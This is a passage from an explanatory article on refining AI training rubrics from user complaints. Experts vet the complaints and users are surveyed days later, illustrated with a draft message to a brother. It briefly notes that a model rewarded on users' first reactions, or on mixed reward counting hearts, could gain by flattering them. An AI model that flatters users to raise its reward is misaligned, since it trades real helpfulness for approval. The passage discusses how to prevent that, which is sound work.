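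Applied to the message to the brother, the process might look like this:

1. The developer finds that users often reject drafts to relatives as "too cold" or "too formal".
2. Writers or counsellors read a sample and decide which complaints point to a general fault. They add a criterion such as "does not use business phrases with family".
3. The model trains on the new rubric, with a strong AI judge and a penalty for padding.
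4. The developer releases the new version to some users and asks them a few days later whether they sent the message and how it went.

The user's first reaction would no longer be a reward, so flattering her wouldn't increase the model's reward. Her complaint would still influence the training, but only after someone else had checked it. With Meta's mixed reward, by contrast, enough hearts could make up for a less helpful answer.

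New complaints would keep the rubric up to date. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a fixed rubric can miss faults that appear only as training changes the model. If training on the new criterion made the drafts too gushing, users would soon object, and the experts could add a criterion against gushing. This would work less well for faults that users can't see, such as outdated medical advice, so experts would also have to look for unreported problems.

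The combination also has drawbacks. Experts might dismiss a complaint because they don't share the user's taste, and a general criterion can't capture what one brother finds hurtful. Waiting several days for each round of answers is also much slower than Cursor's five-hour cycle. Testing the method would still require a control group trained on the same questions with rubrics written without the complaints.
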